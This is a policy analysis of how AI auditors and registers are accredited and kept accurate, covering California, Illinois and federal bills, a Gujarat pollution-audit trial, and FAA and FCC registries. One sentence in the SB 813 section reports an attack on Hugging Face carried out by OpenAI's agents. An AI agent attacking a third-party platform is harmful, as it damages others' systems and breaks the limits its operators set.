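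The final text sets no competence test for registration and gives no ground for refusing an applicant who files the information and pays the fee. A registered auditor must ensure that each audit team collectively has the necessary knowledge and skills, but the auditor judges this itself. The agency can adopt further competence standards, so the requirements may become stricter before the registry opens. The agency must also state prominently that registration isn't an endorsement by the state. But auditors have to display their registration number in advertisements, and some customers will probably mistake it for an endorsement.

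An earlier version of the bill would have required auditors to describe their procedures in enough detail for a third party to assess whether they followed industry best practice, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's legislative analysis, *AB 1405* (2025). The final law drops this requirement and lets auditors redact trade secrets from their filings. Customers will be able to see which standards an auditor names, but perhaps not how it applies them.

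The independence rules are more detailed. An auditor may not evaluate a system that it designed or operated for the client. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client on the matter under audit, and nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the client while taking part in the audit. The final law omits the 2025 version's ban on auditors working for a client for 12 months after an audit. An engineer could therefore approve a developer's controls and apply for a job there days later, as long as they hadn't sought or negotiated one during the audit. The prospect of that job could influence the audit even without any negotiation.

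Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do so. The agency may investigate these reports. An auditor can be removed from the registry for a violation, after written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. The law doesn't provide for routine inspections, so enforcement will depend heavily on complaints. A client who received a lenient audit has little reason to complain, and other people may not know enough to do so, because the auditor doesn't have to give its report to anyone but the client. The auditor's employees are therefore the most likely source of serious complaints.

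Licensed accountants must register, but they satisfy the law's rules on independence and report contents if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards also require competence and independence, but accountants who follow them are exempt from the law's requirement that staff have the right expertise for the particular AI audit. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The board has long experience of judging financial audits, but it would need to acquire the expertise to judge whether someone tested a model's safeguards properly.

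The agency estimated that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Registration fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the registry. If 40 auditors split $5 million equally, each would pay $125,000 a year, which a global accounting firm could easily afford but a four-person firm might not. The agency could charge less if the legislature paid the rest. Otherwise, the fee could do more to exclude small specialist firms than incompetent ones.

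The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, opposed AB 1405 in 2025, arguing that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for professional conduct and sufficient resources. This is a good argument against requiring audits too soon, but a weaker one against this bill, which doesn't require anyone to have an audit and includes some of the conduct rules the group said were missing.

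### California's designated verifiers

SB 813 comes closer to accreditation. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) defines an IVO as an auditor that the agency has designated as having "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of AI systems. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish its application requirements and criteria. Applicants must submit their qualifications and proposed methods, along with any documents the agency needs to verify the application's accuracy. AB 1405 has no equivalent requirement for supporting documents.

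The agency must consider at least four things:

- whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable measures and methods for doing so
- whether it employs or engages people with enough technical expertise
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- whether it is independent of the party it assesses, with no operational or management dependence on that party

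How strictly these criteria screen applicants will depend on what evidence the agency accepts. Requiring a list of degrees and publications would exclude the web designers, but it wouldn't show that an applicant can find a dangerous flaw in a model. The agency could test that directly by giving applicants a model with a hidden fault and seeing who finds it. The law neither requires such a test nor rules it out.

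An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must cover false statements in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, failure to follow appropriate standards, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. The enacted law sets no expiry date for a designation, but IVOs report changes in their funding and application details once a year. An early version would have had the Attorney General designate similar bodies for renewable three-year terms, which would have forced officials to review each one again.

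Companies don't have to use an IVO, and the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. Earlier versions of the bill would have rewarded companies for using one. One version made certification a defence against liability if a model caused injury or damage, and a later one created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, a court can treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A dishonest auditor therefore gains less from designation, because it has less to sell, but developers also have less reason to submit to a demanding assessment.

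A recent investigation shows how hard it can be for an evaluator to stay financially independent. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a news item from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that the investigation used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. This is not evidence that METR softened its findings, but an evaluator that needs such credits for its next investigation depends on the developer even if the developer pays it no fee. SB 813 allows the agency to regulate free computing as a conflict of interest, and a sensible rule would require developers to provide it on fixed terms.

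### Audit duties in Illinois and in the federal bill

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois as the third state to pass this kind of law for large AI developers and the first to require them to hire independent auditors. The law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also says that neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Illinois Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

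Under the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses the auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. But the audit provisions don't specify to whom the auditor must demonstrate this, and they create no register or approval process. If a web design firm hired one such expert for a few weeks, a developer could argue that the firm qualified. The Attorney General might dispute this, but only after the developer had hired the firm.

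The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The auditor must name everyone involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and explain its methods. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy and sends one to the state. Outsiders will therefore have more to examine than in California. But the developer makes the redactions, and the audit provisions entitle officials who ask for the report only to a redacted version.

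In an Illinois audit, the auditor reports on whether the developer complied with the section of the law on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The auditor doesn't have to verify how much compute the developer used, and a company that wrongly considers itself below 10^26 FLOP would never hire an auditor.

The federal FRONTIER Act would use both kinds of auditor. Under the July draft (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), a large frontier developer would hire a third party for an annual compliance audit, on terms close to those in Illinois. The draft sets the revenue test at $50 million over three years, but adds a test of at least $1 billion in spending on AI development. A start-up that spends heavily before it earns much could need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois.

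Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, could only license an applicant after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate. The plan would describe the applicant's methods, its staff's technical qualifications and any subcontractors. Expert panels could advise on individual risks. This is a much stronger test than either Californian law sets out, although later regulations would supply the detail.

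The draft would also require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer hadn't acted. This gives an IVO a reason to report problems that its client would prefer to leave out. However, the threat of revocation is strongest for faults that later become visible, so an IVO that overlooked a rare but catastrophic risk might keep its licence for years.

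The draft protects IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless someone proves wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Supporters could argue that without this protection, no organisation would accept the work, because one claim could exceed everything it owned. But a merely careless IVO would face no damages, and the civil penalties in the same section apply to developers. Licensing would therefore have to be the main way of keeping IVOs careful.

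Officials also can't be sure that enough qualified IVOs will exist. If there were only two or three, officials might hesitate to revoke one's license. The duty to hire an IVO would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client, and GAO would report annually on the market's capacity and independence. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* asked a commission to study IVOs, including the feasibility of licensing them, and report by 1 November 2026.

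### The auditor clause in the White House accord

The voluntary accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 also calls for each company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). The auditor is to assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and report to an independent committee of the company's board.

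The clause doesn't define independence or competence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The companies will meet to set standards themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. A company could satisfy the clause with a thorough investigation or with a short review by a friendly consultant, and the public might not be able to tell which it had commissioned.

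### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Every one of these schemes lets the company choose its auditor, and most expressly let it pay the auditor too. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence of what this arrangement can do to audits, from a two-year field experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, conducted with the state's environmental regulator.

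Gujarat already required highly polluting plants to have yearly audits. The regulator certified the auditors, but each plant chose its own and paid it directly. The economists took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 of them in a reformed system. The other 240 continued as before. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
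2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, set above the going rate so that it would cover a proper audit.
3. Independent engineers returned to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the auditors' measurements. These repeat visits are called back-checks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

The engineers also took measurements at plants under the old system, so the economists could compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions. The auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the engineers' measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain by carelessness, since careless auditors would have made errors in both directions.

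Auditors in the reformed system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully at plants in the reformed system. This result matters most for the design of accreditation because the auditors could measure pollution correctly and did so once their incentives changed. A stricter test of their skills would have missed the main problem.

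The 80 per cent figure is the fall in false reports under the reform, and it is easy to misstate. Harvard Business School's summary for managers, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, says audits were 80 per cent more likely to be falsely favourable when the factory chose and paid the auditor. But if reform cuts 100 false reports to 20, the old system produces five times as many, which is 400 per cent more.

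Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the plants that had polluted most. This was a modest change relative to how widely plants differed from one another, but it came from changing the audits alone, with the same legal limits and regulator. Gujarat later adopted random assignment as policy.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Random assignment without back-checks might have helped less, because an auditor who didn't fear losing the client could still have saved money by inventing readings. The higher fee may also have mattered, since an auditor who is paid too little for a real audit has a reason to skip it.

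AI auditors face the same conflict of interest, because an auditor that displeases a developer may lose next year's contract. But their work often requires more judgement. An engineer can put a probe into a chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, while an AI auditor often has to decide whether a safety procedure is adequate, and two honest auditors may disagree. Frontier developers also face more public attention than a dye factory in Surat, which might discourage crude falsification. The 7 and 59 per cent figures are therefore a poor guide to how often AI auditors will mislead anyone, but they do show that a government can certify auditors, receive their reports every year and still be badly misinformed about an industry.

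### When the accreditor fails

Accreditors can be unreliable too. The US Department of Education recognises private accreditors, which decide whether colleges meet basic standards. Students can generally use federal aid only at accredited colleges. One accreditor, the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS), approved many for-profit colleges, including campuses of Corinthian Colleges and ITT Technical Institute, two large chains that collapsed. The department withdrew its recognition of ACICS in 2016. Education Secretary Betsy DeVos restored it in 2018, after a federal judge found that officials had failed to consider relevant evidence.

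In February 2020, reporters from USA Today and the Argus Leader looked for Reagan National University in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, which the Accrediting Council for Independent Colleges and Schools (ACICS) had accredited, and found no evidence of students, teachers or classes. The US Department of Education opened an inquiry, and its staff later concluded that ACICS fell short of federal standards, with failings in how it monitored colleges and ensured that its reviewers were competent.

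ACICS defended its work and contested the findings. A college can lose its students after an honest inspection, so an empty building in 2020 doesn't by itself prove that the original review was wrong. But an accreditor is also supposed to notice when that happens, and the public learned of this case from two newspapers. An advisory committee voted 11 to 1 in March 2021 to end ACICS's recognition, the department did so that June, and ACICS lost its appeal in August 2022.

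The final decision came two and a half years after the newspaper story. A university with no students harms few people in that time, but an AI auditor could approve several generations of models. California's agency still has to write its procedures for suspending IVOs, and it could include a way to suspend one quickly while an investigation continues. The case also suggests that officials should occasionally visit or retest some of what an accredited body has approved, since the department would have learned more from a single visit to Sioux Falls than from ACICS's own paperwork.

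### Which of the trial's remedies the AI laws adopt

| Scheme | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Back-checks | Official test of competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Random assignment | Central fund | Random sample | Regulator had already certified auditors |
| AB 1405 | Client | Client, in the usual case | None; agency may investigate reports of misconduct | None at entry |
| SB 813 | Company, if it wants an assessment | Company may pay at market rates | None in the statute | Criteria due by 2028 |
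| Illinois | Developer | Developer | None in the audit provisions | None before hiring |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Developer | Developer | None for this audit | None before hiring |
| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Developer, from licensed IVOs | Draft leaves funding rules to regulation | Under Secretary can order findings reproduced | Licence |
| White House accord | Company | Not specified | None | None |

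None of the AI schemes adopts random assignment or payment from a central fund. SB 813, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act's rules for compliance audits forbid fees that depend on the result. This stops a developer from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the developer can still decline to hire the same auditor next year. For example, an auditor who earns $2 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for five years has $10 million at stake, even if every payment is a fixed fee that complies with the law.

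The federal draft comes closest to back-checks. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But the draft doesn't require these checks to be random, regular, or done by a different IVO. Auditors in Gujarat knew someone else would repeat some of their measurements. An IVO that expects a check only after a scandal has less reason to be careful than they did.

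Back-checks would need some adjustment for AI because there would be so few audits. Officials would do better to recheck a few items in every audit than to repeat one audit in five, which would leave a developer's annual audit unchecked in most years. Suppose an auditor confirms the results of 40 safety tests, five of them falsely, and a second team reruns eight tests chosen at random. The team has about a 69 per cent chance of rerunning at least one of the five falsely confirmed tests. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model that the auditor examined, and the second team would need the same access to confidential material as the auditor.

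Random assignment is harder when few auditors are qualified. With only three, a developer would still get the same auditor again about a third of the time. Developers could also object that some auditors lack the right expertise or work for a competitor. A regulator could exclude unsuitable auditors and draw at random from the rest, which would still prevent a developer from promising anyone repeat business.

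Central payment looks the easiest to adopt. New York already divides the cost of administering its law among large frontier developers, and a state could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself. Illinois would probably have to amend its law, which requires each developer to retain its own auditor. The state's first mandatory audits begin in 2028, so legislators have a year to make the change before developers and auditors get used to the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

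## How registers become inflated or out of date, and what corrects them

When officials approve an auditor or accept a developer's filing, they record what was true on that day. A month later the auditor's only expert on biological weapons may leave, or the developer may sell a tenth of its shares to a new investor. Even a register with perfect screening would become less accurate over time unless somebody updated it.

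### Four faults and their causes

Entries go wrong in four ways. Some are false from the start because an applicant lied or made a mistake and nobody noticed. Others become outdated, such as the address of a company that has moved. Some are duplicates, created when the same party files twice, often under slightly different names. Others are defunct because the company has closed or the thing registered no longer exists.

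These faults need different remedies. Screening can stop false entries, but it can't prevent a correct address from going out of date when a company moves. Officials can find many duplicates by comparing the register's entries with one another. Defunct entries are the hardest to remove, because a company that has closed may have nobody left to report it, and an office that waits for corrections could keep the entry indefinitely.

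### The US aircraft registry

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs the world's largest register of civil aircraft, with about 300,000 entries. Safety officials use it to reach owners, and police use it to trace aircraft that carry drugs. GAO's *FAA Needs to Better Prevent, Detect, and Respond to Fraud and Abuse* (2020) reports that many owners and lenders, including foreign ones, prefer American registration, partly because of the FAA's safety standards and partly because registration costs only $5. These advantages give owners who don't qualify a reason to apply.

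The FAA began requiring renewal in 2010 to make its aircraft registry more accurate. Owners had to re-register every civil aircraft between October 2010 and the end of 2013, in batches set by the month of the original registration. After that, they had to renew every three years. The FAA could cancel the registration of any aircraft whose owner didn't respond.

The FAA's aircraft registry shrank from 350,000 aircraft in August 2012 to about 300,000 by 2020, a fall of about 14 per cent. Cancelled registrations may account for much of this, since defunct aircraft have no owners to renew them. But owners also scrap and export aircraft, and neither GAO nor the FAA's other auditors attribute the fall to renewal. The figures are consistent with expiry removing dead entries, but they don't show how many it removed.

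Renewal did much less to improve the accuracy of the entries that remained. In *FAA's Civil Aviation Registry Lacks Information Needed for Aviation Safety and Security* (2013), the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Transportation, which oversees the FAA, found that the agency didn't compare re-registrations with the original records and relied on owners to confirm their own details. As a result, an owner who had given false information in 2005 could submit it again in 2012.

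The auditors also examined aircraft held in trust for people who aren't US citizens. Such people can't normally register an aircraft themselves, so an American trustee registers it for them. In a random sample of 68 of these registrations, 37 lacked important information, such as who had set up the trust or who operated the aircraft. That implies that about 5,600 of the 10,292 registrations (54 per cent) were incomplete, though with a sample this small, the true number could plausibly be from about 4,600 to 6,600.

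The 54 per cent figure applies only to these trusts, which made up about 3 per cent of the registry. The main cause was the form, because the FAA's rules required few documents that identified the people behind a trust. Most of the gaps had therefore probably existed since the first application, and a renewal with the same questions would not fill them. Asking the trustees later was not reliable either. In follow-up work, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory on Registration of Aircraft to U.S. Citizen Trustees* found that some trustees didn't have the information.

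Duplicates were rare. The auditors found 130 records, or about one in 2,700, that had the same make, model and serial number as another record. The FAA had not been looking for duplicates, although comparing those three fields was enough to find them. Even one duplicate could matter after a crash, because investigators might not know which of two owners to contact.

GAO's 2020 investigation better illustrates entries that were false from the start. The FAA still accepted applicants' statements about their identity and ownership without verifying them. It had registered an aircraft to a company whose two supposed members were a man whose identity the applicant had stolen and a "John Doe". The registration lasted about a year, until agents investigating American aircraft abroad discovered the fraud.

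In another case, an aircraft broker forged signatures to register more than 20 aircraft and used the registration certificates to get a $3 million bank loan. One of the real owners couldn't fly his aircraft for two years. The broker also held an FAA dealer certificate and renewed it during the fraud. GAO chose these cases to illustrate weaknesses, so they can't be used to estimate how common fraud is, but they do show that a registrant can renew while committing fraud.

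GAO also compared the registry's addresses with postal data and found that more than 2,000 of them, about 1 per cent, were mail drops with no physical address. In one of its cases, a foreign government had seized an American-registered aircraft and flown it for nearly a year before it crashed. The FAA sent the owner several letters about removing the aircraft from the registry, but the owner had given the address of an agent, who refused them all. An expiry date is useful in such a case because it ends the registration even if nobody replies.

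The FAA has known about many of these problems for years. The inspector general's fifth audit of the registry since 2010 produced basically the same findings as the previous four, according to the trade publication AIN (2019). GAO made 15 recommendations in 2020 and told Congress that the FAA had addressed only three of them by April 2024.

### The robocall database

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, has gone much further than the FAA in removing entries. Since 2021, its Robocall Mitigation Database has listed telephone companies and their plans for stopping illegal automated calls. Other companies must not accept calls directly from a telephone company that isn't listed, so one that loses its entry can barely operate in the United States.

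In 2023 the FCC decided to require more information, including a fuller plan and details of parent companies and affiliates. Every company already on the list had to update its filing by 26 February 2024. The table shows what happened to those that didn't.

| Date | Action by the FCC | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2024 | Emails companies, giving them until 29 April to update | Not stated |
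| 10 December 2024 | Orders companies to correct their filings or explain themselves | 2,411 |
| 6 August 2025 | Removes companies connected with suspected illegal calls | 185 |
| 25 August 2025 | Removes others whose filings are still deficient | 1,203 |
| 24 March 2026 | Issues a new order to correct or explain | 35 |
| 2 September 2026 | Removes companies that ignored the new order | 14 |

The two removals in August 2025 cut the number of filings in the database by about 13.7 per cent, according to a count in *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* by TransNexus, which sells robocall-blocking software. That implies about 10,100 filings before the removals. If the total was similar in December 2024, nearly a quarter of the filings were deficient when the FCC issued its order.

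These filings were not necessarily false. FCC's *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2025), the order for the larger removal, bases it on missing information that the companies had to add by February 2024. Many of the filings may have been complete under the old rules. A regulator that adds a question to its form can make much of its register out of date even though nothing about the companies has changed. New York's office could do the same by adding training compute to its disclosure statement, but it would have far fewer companies to follow up with.

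At most 42 per cent of the 2,411 companies corrected their filings after two warnings, an email and a formal order. The FCC then removed the 1,388 companies whose filings were still deficient. Removal got a much stronger response, and FCC's *Robocall Mitigation Database Filers* (2026) describes a "large influx of requests" from companies that wanted to return. Many of the neglected filings therefore belonged to working businesses that had ignored, missed or misunderstood the warnings.

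The list of removed companies supports this. It includes the Tullahoma Utilities Board, a public utility in Tennessee, and Optus Networks, part of one of Australia's largest telephone companies. It also shows that the database had become untidy. One filer's business name was a ten-digit number. "Community Cable & Broadband, Inc." and "community cable and broadband l l c" had separate entries, which could be duplicates or two related companies.

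Mass removal also put the companies' customers at risk, because other telephone companies had two business days to stop accepting calls from the removed companies. To limit the disruption, the FCC provisionally restored companies that asked to return and had tried to correct their filings. Staff then reviewed these filings and were still sending defect notices in January 2026. The 14 companies removed that September had received at least five notices over about two years. The FCC has warned other companies not to expect provisional reinstatement.

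The FCC sensibly began its removals with companies for which it had evidence of harm as well as a deficient form. According to FCC (2025), all of the first 185 had appeared in at least one "traceback", an investigation that follows a suspicious call back through the networks that carried it. The FCC could have handled the remaining 1,203 in smaller groups to avoid the rush of requests.

The FCC has also changed its rules to prevent another backlog. Its *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2025) sets a base fine of $10,000 for false or inaccurate information and $1,000 for failing to update an entry within ten business days of a change. Both can grow daily until the company corrects the entry, up to a statutory maximum. State attorneys general wanted the highest possible fine for false filings, while some industry groups wanted companies to be able to correct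 honest mistakes first. The FCC chose a middle figure that it can raise for deliberate fraud or lower for minor errors.

The new fines took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the law firm Lerman Senter's *FCC Announces March 1, 2026 Robocall Mitigation Recertification Deadline*. Companies must now also confirm by 1 March each year that their filings are correct. Quirk reports in *FCC Robocall Mitigation Database Re-Certification Deadline Has Passed* that companies that missed the first deadline could not confirm late through the database. It is unclear how many missed it, so it is too early to tell whether yearly confirmation has made the database more accurate.

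### How quickly a correct register goes wrong

The benefit of more frequent renewal depends on how fast entries go out of date. Suppose every entry is correct at first, 10 per cent of the correct entries go wrong each year, and nobody corrects them until renewal. The share that is wrong after t years is:

1 − (1 − r)^t

At a yearly rate r of 0.1, the share of wrong entries after two years is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. This is slightly less than 20 per cent because some entries that would have gone wrong in the second year had already done so in the first.

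An official who consults the register on a random day will usually find it in better condition than that. If entries go wrong at a steady rate, the average share of wrong entries between renewals is:

1 − (1 − (1 − r)^T) / (−T × ln(1 − r))

T is the number of years between renewals, and ln is the natural logarithm. For renewal every two years, the average is about 10 per cent. The table compares this with other intervals.

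| Renewal | Wrong just before renewal | Wrong on average |
|---|---|---|
| Every year, as in the robocall database | 10% | 5% |
| Every two years, as in New York | 19% | 10% |
| Every three years, as for US aircraft from 2010 until January 2023 | 27% | 14% |
| Every seven years, as for US aircraft since January 2023 | 52% | 29% |

Shortening the interval from two years to one would halve the average error and double the number of forms. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to begin work on a rule extending registration from three years to seven for private, noncommercial aircraft. The rule that took effect in January 2023 covers all registered aircraft. It saves owners some paperwork, but under these assumptions it doubles the average error.

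The 10 per cent rate is only an illustration. Details such as contact persons may change faster, while a company's name may stay the same for decades. New York also requires a new statement after a material change, so if companies follow the rule, its error rate should be lower than in the table.

The calculation also assumes that renewal corrects every error, which the aircraft registry shows is optimistic. Suppose it corrects only half, because many registrants confirm their old details without reading them. With renewal every two years, the share of wrong entries would eventually cycle between 16 per cent just after renewal and 32 per cent just before the next, averaging 24 per cent. Yearly renewal of the same quality would give an average of 14 per cent, still worse than the 10 per cent from thorough renewal every two years. A regulator with limited staff may therefore do better to check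 each renewal properly than to require renewal more often.

### When a fine is large enough

Fines can encourage companies to register and to correct their entries between renewals. Whether New York's fine of $1,000 a day is enough depends on how likely officials are to catch a company and how much the company saves by staying off the list.

The main direct saving is the company's share of the scheme's costs, about $1 million a year if ten companies split them equally. A company that the office catches must pay this share as well as the fine. Staying off the list therefore costs more on average than registering only if:

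p > A / (F + A)

Here p is the chance that officials catch the company, A is its share of the costs, and F is the fine. The table applies this to a company with $500 million in revenue that stays off the list for a year. The middle rows add the maximum fines the Attorney General can seek for a first violation and for later ones. The last row assumes New York could instead fine the company 3 per cent of turnover, the EU's percentage limit for providers of general-purpose models.

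| Penalty | Amount | Share of revenue | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily fine alone | $365,000 | 0.073% | 73% |
| Daily fine and $1 million | $1.365 million | 0.27% | 42% |
| Daily fine and $3 million | $3.365 million | 0.67% | 23% |
| 3 per cent of turnover | $15 million | 3% | 6% |

If the daily fine were the only penalty, a company would save money by hiding unless officials had about a three-in-four chance of catching it. For a famous developer the chance is close to 100 per cent, so even this small fine is enough to deter it. An obscure company that has just passed both thresholds might reasonably expect to escape notice. The calculation leaves out damage to the company's reputation, which would make hiding less attractive, and the cost of complying with the law's other duties, which would make hiding more attractive.

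The same fine is much more effective against stale entries, because correcting one is cheap. If a lawyer charges $2,000 to update a list of owners, and leaving it wrong for a year could lead to a $365,000 fine, the correction is worthwhile when the chance of detection is above about 0.5 per cent. To keep entries current, New York needs occasional checks rather than larger fines, because without checks the chance of detection is close to zero and the size of the fine hardly matters.

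New York's law may also be hard to apply to information that has become outdated. According to the New York State Senate text, the daily fine applies to a company that fails to file a disclosure or fails to correct false information. A company whose information was true when filed could argue that it never submitted anything false. Officials could reply that an outdated statement isn't a "current" disclosure, which the law also requires. The FCC avoided this argument by setting a separate fine for failing to update an entry.

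### Comparing the remedies

Letting entries expire unless they are renewed is the best way to remove defunct ones, because officials don't have to find out which companies have closed. This burdens honest registrants little if renewal takes a few minutes, but missing a deadline can have serious consequences. A developer in New York whose statement lapsed because an email went to a former employee would be operating its models illegally. Reminders to all three contact persons and a short grace period would prevent most such lapses.

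Expiry works less well on a duty register. When an auditor's registration lapses, officials can delete the entry because the auditor loses the right to work. But a developer may be glad to leave a list that brings it only costs and obligations. Officials should therefore investigate when a developer's registration lapses, since the company may have closed, fallen below the threshold or decided to hide. If they delete the entry without checking, the register may omit a developer that should still be on it.

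Comparing databases costs little and puts almost no burden on registrants whose details match. It revealed the 130 aircraft records with shared details and the 2,000 mail drops, and comparison with postal data revealed doubtful Medicare addresses. But officials can compare only what they store in a usable form. GAO found that the FAA kept most information about the people behind trusts in files that its systems couldn't readily analyse. New York could avoid this by collecting each owner's name and stake in separate fields rather than in an uploaded document.

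Sharing data between registers can also hide errors. The robocall database automatically copies each company's name and address from the FCC's general registration system, so if the address there is out of date, the two records will match but both will be wrong. Comparing records is useful only if the second one comes from a separate source, such as a tax office or a company register.

There is less evidence that fees improve accuracy. In principle, a renewal fee gives the owner of a scrapped aircraft a reason to let its registration lapse, but the FAA's fee is too small to make much difference. It has been $5 since 1964, and GAO calculated that inflation would have raised it to $41 by 2019. At about 71,000 applications a year, which GAO reported in 2020, the $5 fee brought in roughly $355,000, and a $41 fee would have brought in $2.9 million. The higher fee would still be trivial for most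 aircraft owners, but it could pay for some of the identity checks that the FAA says it lacks the resources to make.

The FCC has adopted a $100 fee for filings and yearly confirmations, but it was not yet in force in February 2026, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2026). New York's cost-sharing rule gives developers a much stronger incentive to remove outdated entries. A developer that no longer meets the revenue test is unlikely to pay $1 million a year to stay on the list, so developers should withdraw most defunct entries themselves, but the charge also gives companies that still qualify a reason to leave.

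Random audits are good at measuring errors. The inspector general needed only 68 records to show that incomplete trust registrations were common. But an audit corrects only the records in its sample, unless it persuades other registrants to be more careful. The pollution trial in Gujarat suggests that random checks can do that, but the researchers introduced them together with other reforms and couldn't isolate their effect. Audits also burden honest registrants, so officials should keep them short unless they find a problem.

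Removal has the clearest immediate effect and the most serious drawback. It cleared 1,388 deficient filings from the robocall database in one month and prompted companies to reply after earlier warnings had failed. It also threatened to cut off the customers of companies whose only fault was neglecting a form. The FCC requires removed companies to get permission before they file again, a useful precaution because a dishonest company could otherwise return the next day. Officials would still need to check the owners of new applicants, or the same people could come back under another name.

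### What to expect in AI registers

On a list of a few dozen frontier developers, false identities and defunct companies should be rare, because officials and journalists know most of the companies well. Outdated ownership details are a bigger risk, because private AI companies raise money often and each round can bring in an owner with more than 5 per cent or dilute an existing owner below that threshold. With 24 entries and the 10 per cent rate from the example, officials would expect four or five outdated entries just before a two-year renewal. One employee could phone all 24 companies in a day or two and compare their answers with investment records.

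A register could contain duplicates if a parent company and its subsidiary both file, or if a developer files again under a new name after a merger. A permanent identification number for each company would prevent most of these. Duplicates would be harder to prevent in a register of models, because developers release new versions every few months and officials may disagree about whether two versions are the same model. An early example is the difficulty of counting GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol for training-data summaries.

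Models also become defunct less obviously than companies do. A developer can stop selling a chatbot but keep using it internally. If the developer has published the model's weights, other people can run copies for years after the developer has abandoned it. An official list would need to distinguish models that a company still sells from those it no longer supports, or readers could assume that an old model is harmless.

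A larger register of auditors is likely to have all four faults. Small consultancies open and close, and a firm may lose the one employee who made it competent. Registration also helps an auditor win business, so a firm has little reason to report that its expert has left. If a register begins with 40 auditors and 10 per cent of them close each year, about eight entries will be defunct after two years unless registrations expire.

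California's designation of independent verification organisations has no expiry date, although the organisations must report changes every year. One that has closed may send no report, so the agency should treat a missing report as a reason to suspend the designation. For working auditors, yearly confirmation could update simple facts such as addresses, but it wouldn't show whether the remaining staff can still do the work. If officials re-examined one auditor in five at random each year, each firm would have about a 50% chance of being examined within three years. With 40 auditors, this would require eight examinations a year.
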